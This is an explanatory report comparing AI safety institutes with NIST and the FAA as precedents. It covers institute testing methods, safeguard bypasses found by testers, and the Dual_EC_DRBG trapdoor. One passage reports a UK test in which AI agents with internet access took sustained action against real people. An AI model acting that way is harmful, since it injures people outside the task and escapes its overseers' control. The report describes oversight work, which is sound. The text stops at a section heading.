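# Government technical agencies as precedents for AI safety institutes

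## What AI safety institutes are and why older agencies serve as models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies the most advanced artificial intelligence models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Most have no legal power over the companies whose models they test. They give expert advice, which others are free to ignore, whereas a regulator has legal power to set binding rules, inspect, refuse permission or punish.

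The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out its mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It also stated that the institute would not be a regulator and would not be responsible for companies' decisions to release models.

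Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, "super intelligence" being that administration's term for AI in general. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the body to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but that it continued testing. It has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts its total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.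 According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its remit covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. The remit also extends beyond safety testing to comparing American systems with those of adversaries and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because it enforces a law. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office can now demand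 information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission still tries technical talks with companies first and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail.

The Office has legal power but not a large staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In 2024, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the think tank CFG, argued that the Office was not really a safety institute. The Office had the broadest scope of any body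 in the group, and more than 104 days after its launch, its AI safety unit still had no head. CFG's researchers also suspected that a tester with the power to punish would find it harder to win companies' trust. That is a reasonable worry, though in 2024 nobody had evidence either way.

### What an institute does with a model

An institute's work follows the release schedules of a handful of companies. UK AISI cannot test every model, so it picks models by their likely danger, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) named the computing power used in training as one rough guide. The developer then grants access, ideally some weeks before release. American developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can learn what the model can do as well as what it refuses to do.

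The institutes then test the models in several ways. The simplest tests are sets of questions on a dangerous subject, and a second AI model marks the answers against a key written by human experts. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the British testers saw accuracy rise from about 5 percent for models from 2021 to 60 percent for models from 2023. Testers often give AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, a "capture the flag" exercise. The agent must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text, which makes scoring automatic. In red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the AI's help to people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

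Nobody can run every test on every model before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these show a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another week or two on manual work, such as refining prompts and devising new attacks on the safeguards. A serious finding then leads to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute's staff acknowledged that they did not know how often a quicker test gives a reassuring result that a more thorough one would overturn.

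The tests carry risks of their own. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test, reported that August, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

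Results go first to the developer, often as a list of weaknesses to repair. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has described work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which British and American testers found weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and helped fix them. Governments also get the findings. In Washington, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives feedback on the tests. In London, the results inform policy and reach national security officials. The public sees only some results, because UK AISI holds back sensitive ones. It also keeps its methods confidential, since a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. UK AISI does publish some specific findings on its website, such as that two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

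A model that does well in testing does not receive a certificate. Certification is a formal finding that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, such as an assay office's hallmark on a gold ring. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the British institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. One reason is that certification needs settled requirements, and this field has hardly any.

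Such requirements usually begin as standards, which are published specifications or methods that are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A4 paper is voluntary, for example, but a printer that takes only another size will not sell in Europe. Both institutes are working towards standards for AI. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI Security Institute staff said they hoped to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

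Licensing goes further than any of this because it requires a person or company to get permission before acting, as a driver must hold a licence before driving. No institute licenses AI models, but a request can be hard to distinguish from a requirement. According to the news story *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a broad release. The order expressly disclaimed a licensing regime. Later that month, before any such process existed and two weeks after Anthropic received an export control directive, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release. A company in OpenAI's position could reasonably doubt that the request was optional.

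### Why the job is hard

AI developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, a situation economists call information asymmetry. They know what went into a model, how it behaved in training and which tests it failed. When the British government set up its institute, it noted that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies and that no outsider could verify the results. An institute narrows this gap, but how far depends largely on the kind of access the companies give it. The essay *AI Safety Institutes*, on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out that questioning a finished model through an ordinary interface may not be enough for a thorough test. Testers may need to study the model as it was before its final training, or to look at its internal workings.

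Companies can also withdraw access, or come under pressure to do so. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British testers for the second time within a month. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned after 17 days. UK AISI had no legal power to demand it. The pressure came from a foreign government, whereas most of the older agencies used for comparison oversaw domestic firms.

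The third part of the problem is pay, because AI companies want to hire the same people who can test advanced models, and they pay them more than governments do. UK AISI has still recruited well. Its early recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI, and it opened an office in San Francisco to be near potential recruits.

Hiring from industry brings in knowledge, but it also brings ties to companies. Such ties can contribute to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. For example, a restaurant inspector who hopes to manage one of the restaurants she inspects might write increasingly lenient reports. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* records the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An advisory institute has no legal powers for industry to capture, but it can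 still become lenient because it relies on voluntary access to models. If it embarrasses a developer, it may not get to see that developer's next model.

### Four questions to ask of an older agency

Ilott and Leung wrote that in 2023 "there was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be". But many older bodies had faced parts of the same problem. Aircraft and drug manufacturers, for example, know more about their products than any inspector does. In 2023 the British government compared some of the institute's planned ways of sharing information with established practice in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety.

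Nine cases are especially useful for comparison. Five are American: NIST, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the crash investigators of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the nuclear weapons laboratories, which the state owns and contractors run. Four are British: the National Cyber Security Centre, the Health and Safety Executive, the offshore oil regime before and after the Piper Alpha disaster, and the Building Research Establishment, a state laboratory that the government privatised. Because these bodies differ so much in size, age and purpose, they are compared here on the same four questions.

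1. Where does the expertise come from? An agency can train its own scientists, hire from industry, pay contractors or rely on the regulated firms' engineers. Each choice affects what the agency can check for itself.
2. What makes firms comply? Legal force is one answer. Others include a customer who insists, an insurer, fear of bad publicity, and the plain usefulness of the agency's advice.
3. Who can put pressure on the body? Industry is the obvious candidate, but a minister with a budget to cut or a trade policy to protect can do as much damage, and so can a foreign government, as the events of September 2026 showed.
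4. How did its powers change? Some advisers acquire legal authority, others never want it, and a few bodies lose what they had.

The institutes already differ on the last of these. In late 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed a government plan to define UK AISI's role in an Act of Parliament. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, July 2025) found that the new government had not yet kept its promise to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, and proposed a flexible regulator for the purpose. In November 2026 UK AISI still had no power to compel access. The EU, by contrast, passed its law first, and its AI Office has had to find the experts afterwards.

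### What a precedent can and cannot show

A precedent shows that something is possible. If an agency without legal powers kept an industry's cooperation for fifty years, that would refute the claim that voluntary arrangements always collapse. It would not show how often they last, or that one would last among AI companies. Similarly, a regulator that ended up serving its industry shows that close ties to industry can corrupt a regulator, but not that they always do.

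It also takes some work to identify why an agency succeeded. It may have had excellent engineers, a frightened industry and a friendly legislature all at once, and historians tend to credit the factor they were writing about. Lessons from these cases are therefore most useful when they state the circumstances in which an arrangement worked, so that readers can ask whether those circumstances hold for AI.

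Another difficulty is that people choose precedents from the agencies they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that survived and became famous. Few histories exist of agencies that ministers closed, merged or underfunded. Studying only the survivors does not show why they succeeded, because the failed agencies may have shared the same features. For example, if every long-lived agency had its own laboratory, that would be evidence in favour of laboratories only if the agencies that disappeared had tended to lack them.

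Disasters also bias the sample. Writers favor accidents that shocked a country and led its parliament to give an agency real power. They leave out accidents that led to no reform, and they leave out agencies that prevented accidents because there was no event to write about. Anyone who reads only the famous cases will probably overestimate how reliably a catastrophe leads to a stronger regulator. Including the Building Research Establishment and the offshore regime that failed before Piper Alpha corrects some of this bias, but not all of it, because both cases are well documented and obscure failures are not.

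## NIST: a measurement agency without regulatory power

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in March 1901 and renamed it NIST in 1988. Before 1901 the United States had no proper national measurement laboratory. American instrument makers sent their devices abroad for calibration, and the size of a gallon varied from place to place. The Constitution lets Congress fix the standard of weights and measures, but Congress gave the Bureau no inspectors and no power to fine anyone. States and cities continued to check shopkeepers' scales.

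The Bureau gained its expertise by doing its own research. Its first director, the physicist Samuel Stratton, built laboratories in Washington and hired young physicists and chemists to work in them. Four of the agency's physicists have won Nobel prizes since 1997. From around 1920, trade associations also paid for their own researchers to spend time at the Bureau, which regularly brought its staff practical problems from industry.

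### How a measurement becomes a rule

NIST's influence starts with measurements that give the same answer in every laboratory. In 1905 American foundries, whose chemists often disagreed about the composition of a batch of iron, asked the Bureau to take over the production of standard samples. The Bureau analysed a uniform batch of iron by several methods and sold small quantities of it with a certificate of its composition. A foundry's chemist could analyse the same iron and compare the result with the certificate to check the foundry's own method. NIST now sells more than a thousand of these reference materials, including a peanut butter. It cannot require food laboratories to buy the peanut butter, but they do because a customer who disputes their results will want to know what they checked their instruments against.

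A reference material lets a firm measure correctly, but somebody still has to decide what result is good enough. In the United States, a private committee of manufacturers, buyers and engineers usually decides this by writing a voluntary standard. NIST's staff sit on many such committees and supply them with measurements. Adoption can be very slow. When Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews arrived from other cities with hoses that did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The Bureau collected more than 600 varieties of hose coupling, and the fire protection industry agreed on a national standard the following year. A century later, NIST found that only 18 of the 48 largest American cities had installed standard hydrants.

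A voluntary standard becomes binding when a law, a contract or an order cites it. NIST publishes a handbook of tolerances for commercial weighing and measuring devices, and the states have written it into their own laws. A county inspector who draws five gallons from a petrol pump in regular use fails the pump if the amount is off by more than six cubic inches. Federal air pollution rules require power stations to calibrate their chimney monitors with gases traceable to NIST's reference gases. NIST supplied the technical content in both cases, and other officials inspect and punish.

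The Cybersecurity Framework went through the whole sequence within a few years. In 2012 a bill on the computer security of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure failed in the Senate, partly because the US Chamber of Commerce feared it would lead to mandatory rules. President Obama turned to NIST instead, and in February 2013 gave it a year to produce a voluntary framework. NIST spent much of that year holding public workshops at which companies described what they already did. It published the framework on 12 February 2014. The document grouped good practice under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divided these into 98 outcomes, such as the protection of stored data. For each outcome, NIST listed existing standards that a company could use to achieve it. Very little of this was new, which made it easy for firms to accept.

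In December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role in developing the cybersecurity framework into law and barred federal and state agencies from using information that a company gives NIST for this work to regulate that company. The framework then began to acquire legal force. In May 2017 President Trump ordered the head of every federal agency to use it. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses that follow it, or one of several similar frameworks, a legal defence if they are sued over a data breach.

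The Pentagon went further with a related NIST document, Special Publication 800-171. Since the end of 2017 it has made contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information meet the document's 110 requirements, and in November 2025 it began requiring an assessment of compliance before awarding some new contracts. A small machine shop that makes aircraft parts might reasonably regard this as regulation, although NIST cannot inspect the shop.

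NIST can also influence a market by publishing test results. Companies that sell face recognition software can submit it to NIST, which runs it on photographs the companies never see and publishes the results. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes how customers use the rankings to compare brands. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms for differences between demographic groups. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Submission is voluntary, but a police force or airport choosing a system may ask why a company's software is missing from the rankings.

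### The battery additive affair

Other bodies act on NIST's findings, so a firm harmed by a finding has a reason to attack the agency. Jess Ritchie of Oakland, California, sold AD-X2, a powder made mostly of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate that he said would revive worn car batteries. The Bureau had tested battery additives for decades without finding a useful one, and its chemists found no benefit from Ritchie's either. The Post Office relied on their work in February 1953 when it moved to stop his mail-order sales as fraudulent.

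Ritchie had the support of satisfied customers and of friends in the Senate, where the small business committee had commissioned tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and presented them as a vindication. The new administration also sympathised with small businessmen, and President Eisenhower's Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, whose department included the Bureau, was a manufacturer himself. The Postmaster General suspended the order against Ritchie, and in late March Weeks asked for the resignation of the Bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin. Weeks told senators that the Bureau's staff "discount entirely the play of the marketplace". He thought the experience of customers who kept buying the powder should carry some weight against the chemists' findings, but it was weak evidence, since a neglected battery often recovers after a careful recharge, with or without a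 powder in it.

The reaction surprised Weeks. Scientific societies protested, and newspapers reported that as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff were ready to resign. In April Weeks let Astin stay while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the Bureau's work, and in August he made the reinstatement permanent. That autumn the committee reported that the Bureau's tests were sound and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969.

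The law did not protect Astin. The Bureau had existed by statute for half a century, and its director was appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, yet a Secretary with a grievance on behalf of one small company could push him out in a few weeks. Astin got his job back because his staff could credibly threaten to leave and outside scientists could examine the Bureau's evidence for themselves.

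### A standard with a hidden key

Sixty years later, the damage came from another part of the government, the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST writes the cryptographic standards that federal agencies must use, and much of the private sector adopts them too. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which employs many of the country's best cryptographers and also breaks other people's codes.

In 2006 NIST published a set of four recommended random-number generators. Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess, so a predictable generator makes everything that uses it insecure. The NSA largely designed one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible.

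The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s, takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, drops the top 16 bits and releases the rest. To get its next secret number, it multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point.

Someone who chose P and Q so that P = dQ, and kept the number d, could take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to get a short list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate is right, and the holder of d can then predict everything the generator produces.

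Nobody has published a proof that the NSA kept such a number, but the standard did not explain where Q came from. Emails that NIST later released show that John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, had asked about this in 2004. Another drafter replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing Q and that he could not discuss the matter publicly. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference how the trapdoor would work. NIST left the generator in place. Federal certification rules spread the problem, because a company that wanted its implementation of the generator certified had to use the suspect points.

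In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and the *New York Times* named this one. NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard", advised everyone to stop using the generator and later removed it. In 2014, a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reviewed NIST's process and concluded that NIST had too few cryptographers and had deferred too much to the NSA. The panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep public records of how it reached its decisions, and make sure it could reject bad advice from the NSA.

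NIST had already used a better process, an open competition, to choose an encryption standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose designs. It published the 15 acceptable candidates and let the entrants attack each other's designs. The winner, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. NIST used the same approach from 2016 to choose encryption that could withstand quantum computers. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the surviving candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. The competition was meant to find such flaws before a design became a standard. NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

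These competitions did not require trust in NIST's motives, because outsiders could check the reasoning at each stage. They were also slow. AES took nearly five years, and the first post-quantum standards took nearly eight, which is longer than ChatGPT has been available.

### The AI centre inside NIST

The US AI Safety Institute at first followed the usual NIST pattern. Brookings records that more than 280 organisations joined a consortium to help write guidelines, and that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the institute access to their major models before and after release. In November 2024 the institute reported that publicly known techniques could get past the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later it reported that OpenAI's o1 performed better than earlier models in some areas and worse in others.

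The centre's priorities changed when it was renamed in June 2025. By March 2026, slides from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, none of which mentioned "safety": spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The centre then lost two leaders in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a resignation, but Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House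 committee that deals with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held the post when the Associated Press looked into the centre in November.

#### The order to stop publishing

The voluntary process for sharing models came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as covering the security of government systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on AI security. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Some officials thought this gave another group work the centre was already doing. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported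 that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and noted that OpenAI had called for strengthening the centre only the week before.

The centre still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, during the pause. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from seven months earlier and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber attacks. The other assessment, published jointly with UK AISI, covered Kimi K3. In August, Khanna complained that the centre's assessments of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, which the administration had told it to study in its own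 AI plan.

There may be good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps to build a weapon is itself dangerous. That would justify withholding particular findings, as UK AISI does, but a general pause in publication is harder to defend. And if the centre publishes only the weaknesses of Chinese models, foreign readers will start to treat its reports as trade policy.

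Republicans objected as well as Democrats. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible and described NIST's experts as a trusted resource for AI companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also pointed out that under the new order the NSA's director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. After Dual_EC_DRBG, the outside reviewers had wanted NIST to be able to check and reject the NSA's judgements, but the order gave the NSA more power than NIST over cyber testing of AI from the start.

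#### Decisions made elsewhere

The centre had little influence on the two biggest government decisions about AI models that summer, which concerned Anthropic's most advanced model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 12 June the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence for distributing the Anthropic model, which the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called a significant new use of the Act's powers. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence. The debate involved the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

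This is odd, because the Commerce Department had both the testers and the legal power. Usually, NIST publishes a method or threshold, and a regulator cites and enforces it. Here the department had no published threshold to cite, so officials had to argue the case from scratch, and the people with the best access to the president had the most influence. An agreed measure of when a model is too dangerous to release might have changed that, but nobody had one. A better-staffed centre would not necessarily have helped.

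Transformer also compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside these models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none from the American centre. The centre may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not credit to it, but the comparison suggests that the British testers were more useful to American firms than the American ones were.

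By autumn it was unclear who the centre reported to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run the centre. In November the Associated Press spoke to two former officials, who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes critics who fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Other people told the reporter that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could happen, since Kratsios and Cairncross have far more influence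 than an acting director at NIST, but findings that pass through their offices would be handled by people with a stake in the administration's AI policy.

#### The technical work that continued

Throughout, the centre kept producing the kind of document that NIST has always produced. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide to measuring uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, and asked for comments (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Around the same time it issued key practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI. Other parts of NIST also work on AI. In July NIST announced a programme that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), much as its face recognition tests use photographs that developers never see.

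This work could acquire legal force through federal purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum between the centre and the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, to support the evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase. If federal contracts start to require that a model pass an evaluation, companies that want government business will have to comply, as defence contractors do with Special Publication 800-171. But such a requirement would reach only firms that want to sell to the government, and even they could keep a separate, safer version of their model for federal customers.

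### Money and bills

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in 2026. Transformer puts the centre's budget at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Associated Press put the centre's allocation at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios differ because only Transformer's includes the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

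No Act of Congress sets out the centre's current responsibilities, so an administration can change them at will. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has tried to fix this since 2024. His AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law, rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the funding "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew one that would have lifted a cap on the number of technical experts the centre may hire. According to Transformer, a procedural rule barred the committee from going above $20 million. Even if the bill became law, Congress would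 still have to appropriate the money each year.

The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency there. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move the centre directly, authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. That draft stalled because most Democrats opposed its provision overriding many state AI laws. In July the two sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

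None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether NIST is the right host

The best argument for NIST is that companies will show things to a measurement laboratory that they would hide from a regulator. Five leading developers have signed testing agreements with the centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs when the administration's priorities changed. This cooperation is not very strong evidence of trust, though, because a firm gives up little by cooperating with a tester that cannot stop a release and, since June, has largely been unable to publish what it finds. Cases in which the centre's findings harmed a company would provide better evidence, but there are few of them.

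NIST's scientific staff are a stronger asset. AI evaluation is a young field, and a measurement laboratory knows many of its statistical problems well, such as how much a score would change if the testers had drawn a different set of questions. NIST has published guidance on the statistical validity of AI evaluations and on monitoring models after release. A new agency would have to build this competence from scratch. NIST also has a reputation for neutrality, which Brookings relied on when it argued in 2025 that an AI tester at NIST could do for general-purpose models what the face recognition programme had done for its field. But according to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the centre's formal mission now includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality.

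Critics object to the centre's small budget, lack of legal power and parent department. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre. It also reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The AD-X2 affair is good evidence for this worry, since Weeks was defending a business against his own department's laboratory.

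The events of 2026 support it less clearly. The White House removed Burns, White House officials took part in the order to stop publishing, and the dispute over Anthropic's model reached well beyond the Commerce Department. A centre at the Department of Energy would have answered to the same president. Moving the centre there might bring more money and better computers, but probably not more independence. The move would also separate the testers from the laboratory whose reputation helps them.

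Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, and might reassure experts who hesitate to join something that could disappear in the next reorganisation. It would not be enough to protect a director whose findings are unwelcome, as Astin's dismissal showed. He got his job back because outside scientists could check the Bureau's battery tests and confirm that they were right. Outsiders cannot check an AI evaluation they have never seen, so a legal duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would probably protect the centre more than moving it to another agency.

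## The FAA: aircraft certification done largely by the manufacturer's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the legal power that NIST lacks. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner to American airlines until the agency approves the design, and the agency can ground every aircraft of a type within hours. But the manufacturer's own engineers do most of the checking for an approval.

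In the 1920s, aircraft makers and the first airlines asked for federal regulation because frequent crashes frightened customers away. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Until 1996, the agency also had a legal duty to promote aviation.

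### How the FAA approves an airliner

The most important approval is the type certificate, which covers a design. The FAA also approves the factory with a production certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

A manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, and the two agree on which rules the design must meet. Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations covers large airframes and Part 33 covers engines. If the design includes a feature the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes a special condition for it. The manufacturer then submits a plan for proving compliance with each rule by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Its engineers do this work and write it up, which the FAA calls showing compliance. Someone acting for the FAA examines the evidence and decides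 whether it is good enough, which the FAA calls finding compliance. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft, and a separate group of specialists decides how much training airline pilots will need. The FAA issues the certificate once compliance has been found for every rule. The process usually takes five to nine years for a completely new airliner.

Even a rule that sounds simple can be hard to apply. Engines must be able to swallow birds, for example, so testers fire birds from a cannon into an engine running at high speed. The sociologist John Downer described how much judgement this takes in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009). The birds must hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, so engineers have to agree which point that is. It is usually the front edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the greatest stress elsewhere. The FAA fires the birds at 200 knots, roughly an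 airliner's speed at takeoff and landing. Critics pointed out that airliners may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The agency replied that a faster bird makes the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Bird strikes are a small part of certifying an engine, which is one part of certifying an aircraft.

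### From designees to company units

The person who finds compliance is usually a designee, whom the FAA has authorised to make findings on its behalf. Congress first allowed the practice in the 1920s. By 2004 there were about 13,400 designees, including doctors who examine pilots. For new aircraft, the important ones were the Designated Engineering Representatives, senior engineers who typically had 15 to 20 years' experience and worked on the aircraft they assessed. The manufacturer usually nominated and paid them, while the FAA chose, trained and supervised them. In principle they did the routine work, and FAA staff made the important decisions, such as how to design the tests.

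Figures that Downer gathered from official audits show how far practice had moved from this principle. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of engineering designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 percent, while FAA certification staff grew by 31 percent. The number of designees per staff member rose from about 3 to 11, and it passed 30 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. In 1993 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that designees were doing 90 to 95 percent of all regulatory activities.

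A high ratio of designees to supervisors can be acceptable for routine checks, but designees were no longer doing only those. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that FAA staff had delegated practically all of the certification work on the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400, an advanced computer system for its time, because they did not know it well enough to contribute to the tests or verify the results. The branches responsible for advanced computers delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans. Branches that dealt with aircraft structures, a more familiar subject, delegated less.

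In 2005 the FAA changed who supervised the designees by introducing Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a unit inside the company instead of appointing engineers one by one. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. The company ran the unit, chose its members under FAA-approved procedures, and managed their daily work, while an FAA office near Seattle oversaw the unit as a whole. This saved the agency a lot of administration, but it also gave the FAA less direct contact with the people making findings in its name. Designees with doubts had previously dealt directly with an FAA engineer, but now they usually raised them first with a Boeing manager.

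### Judging people instead of machines

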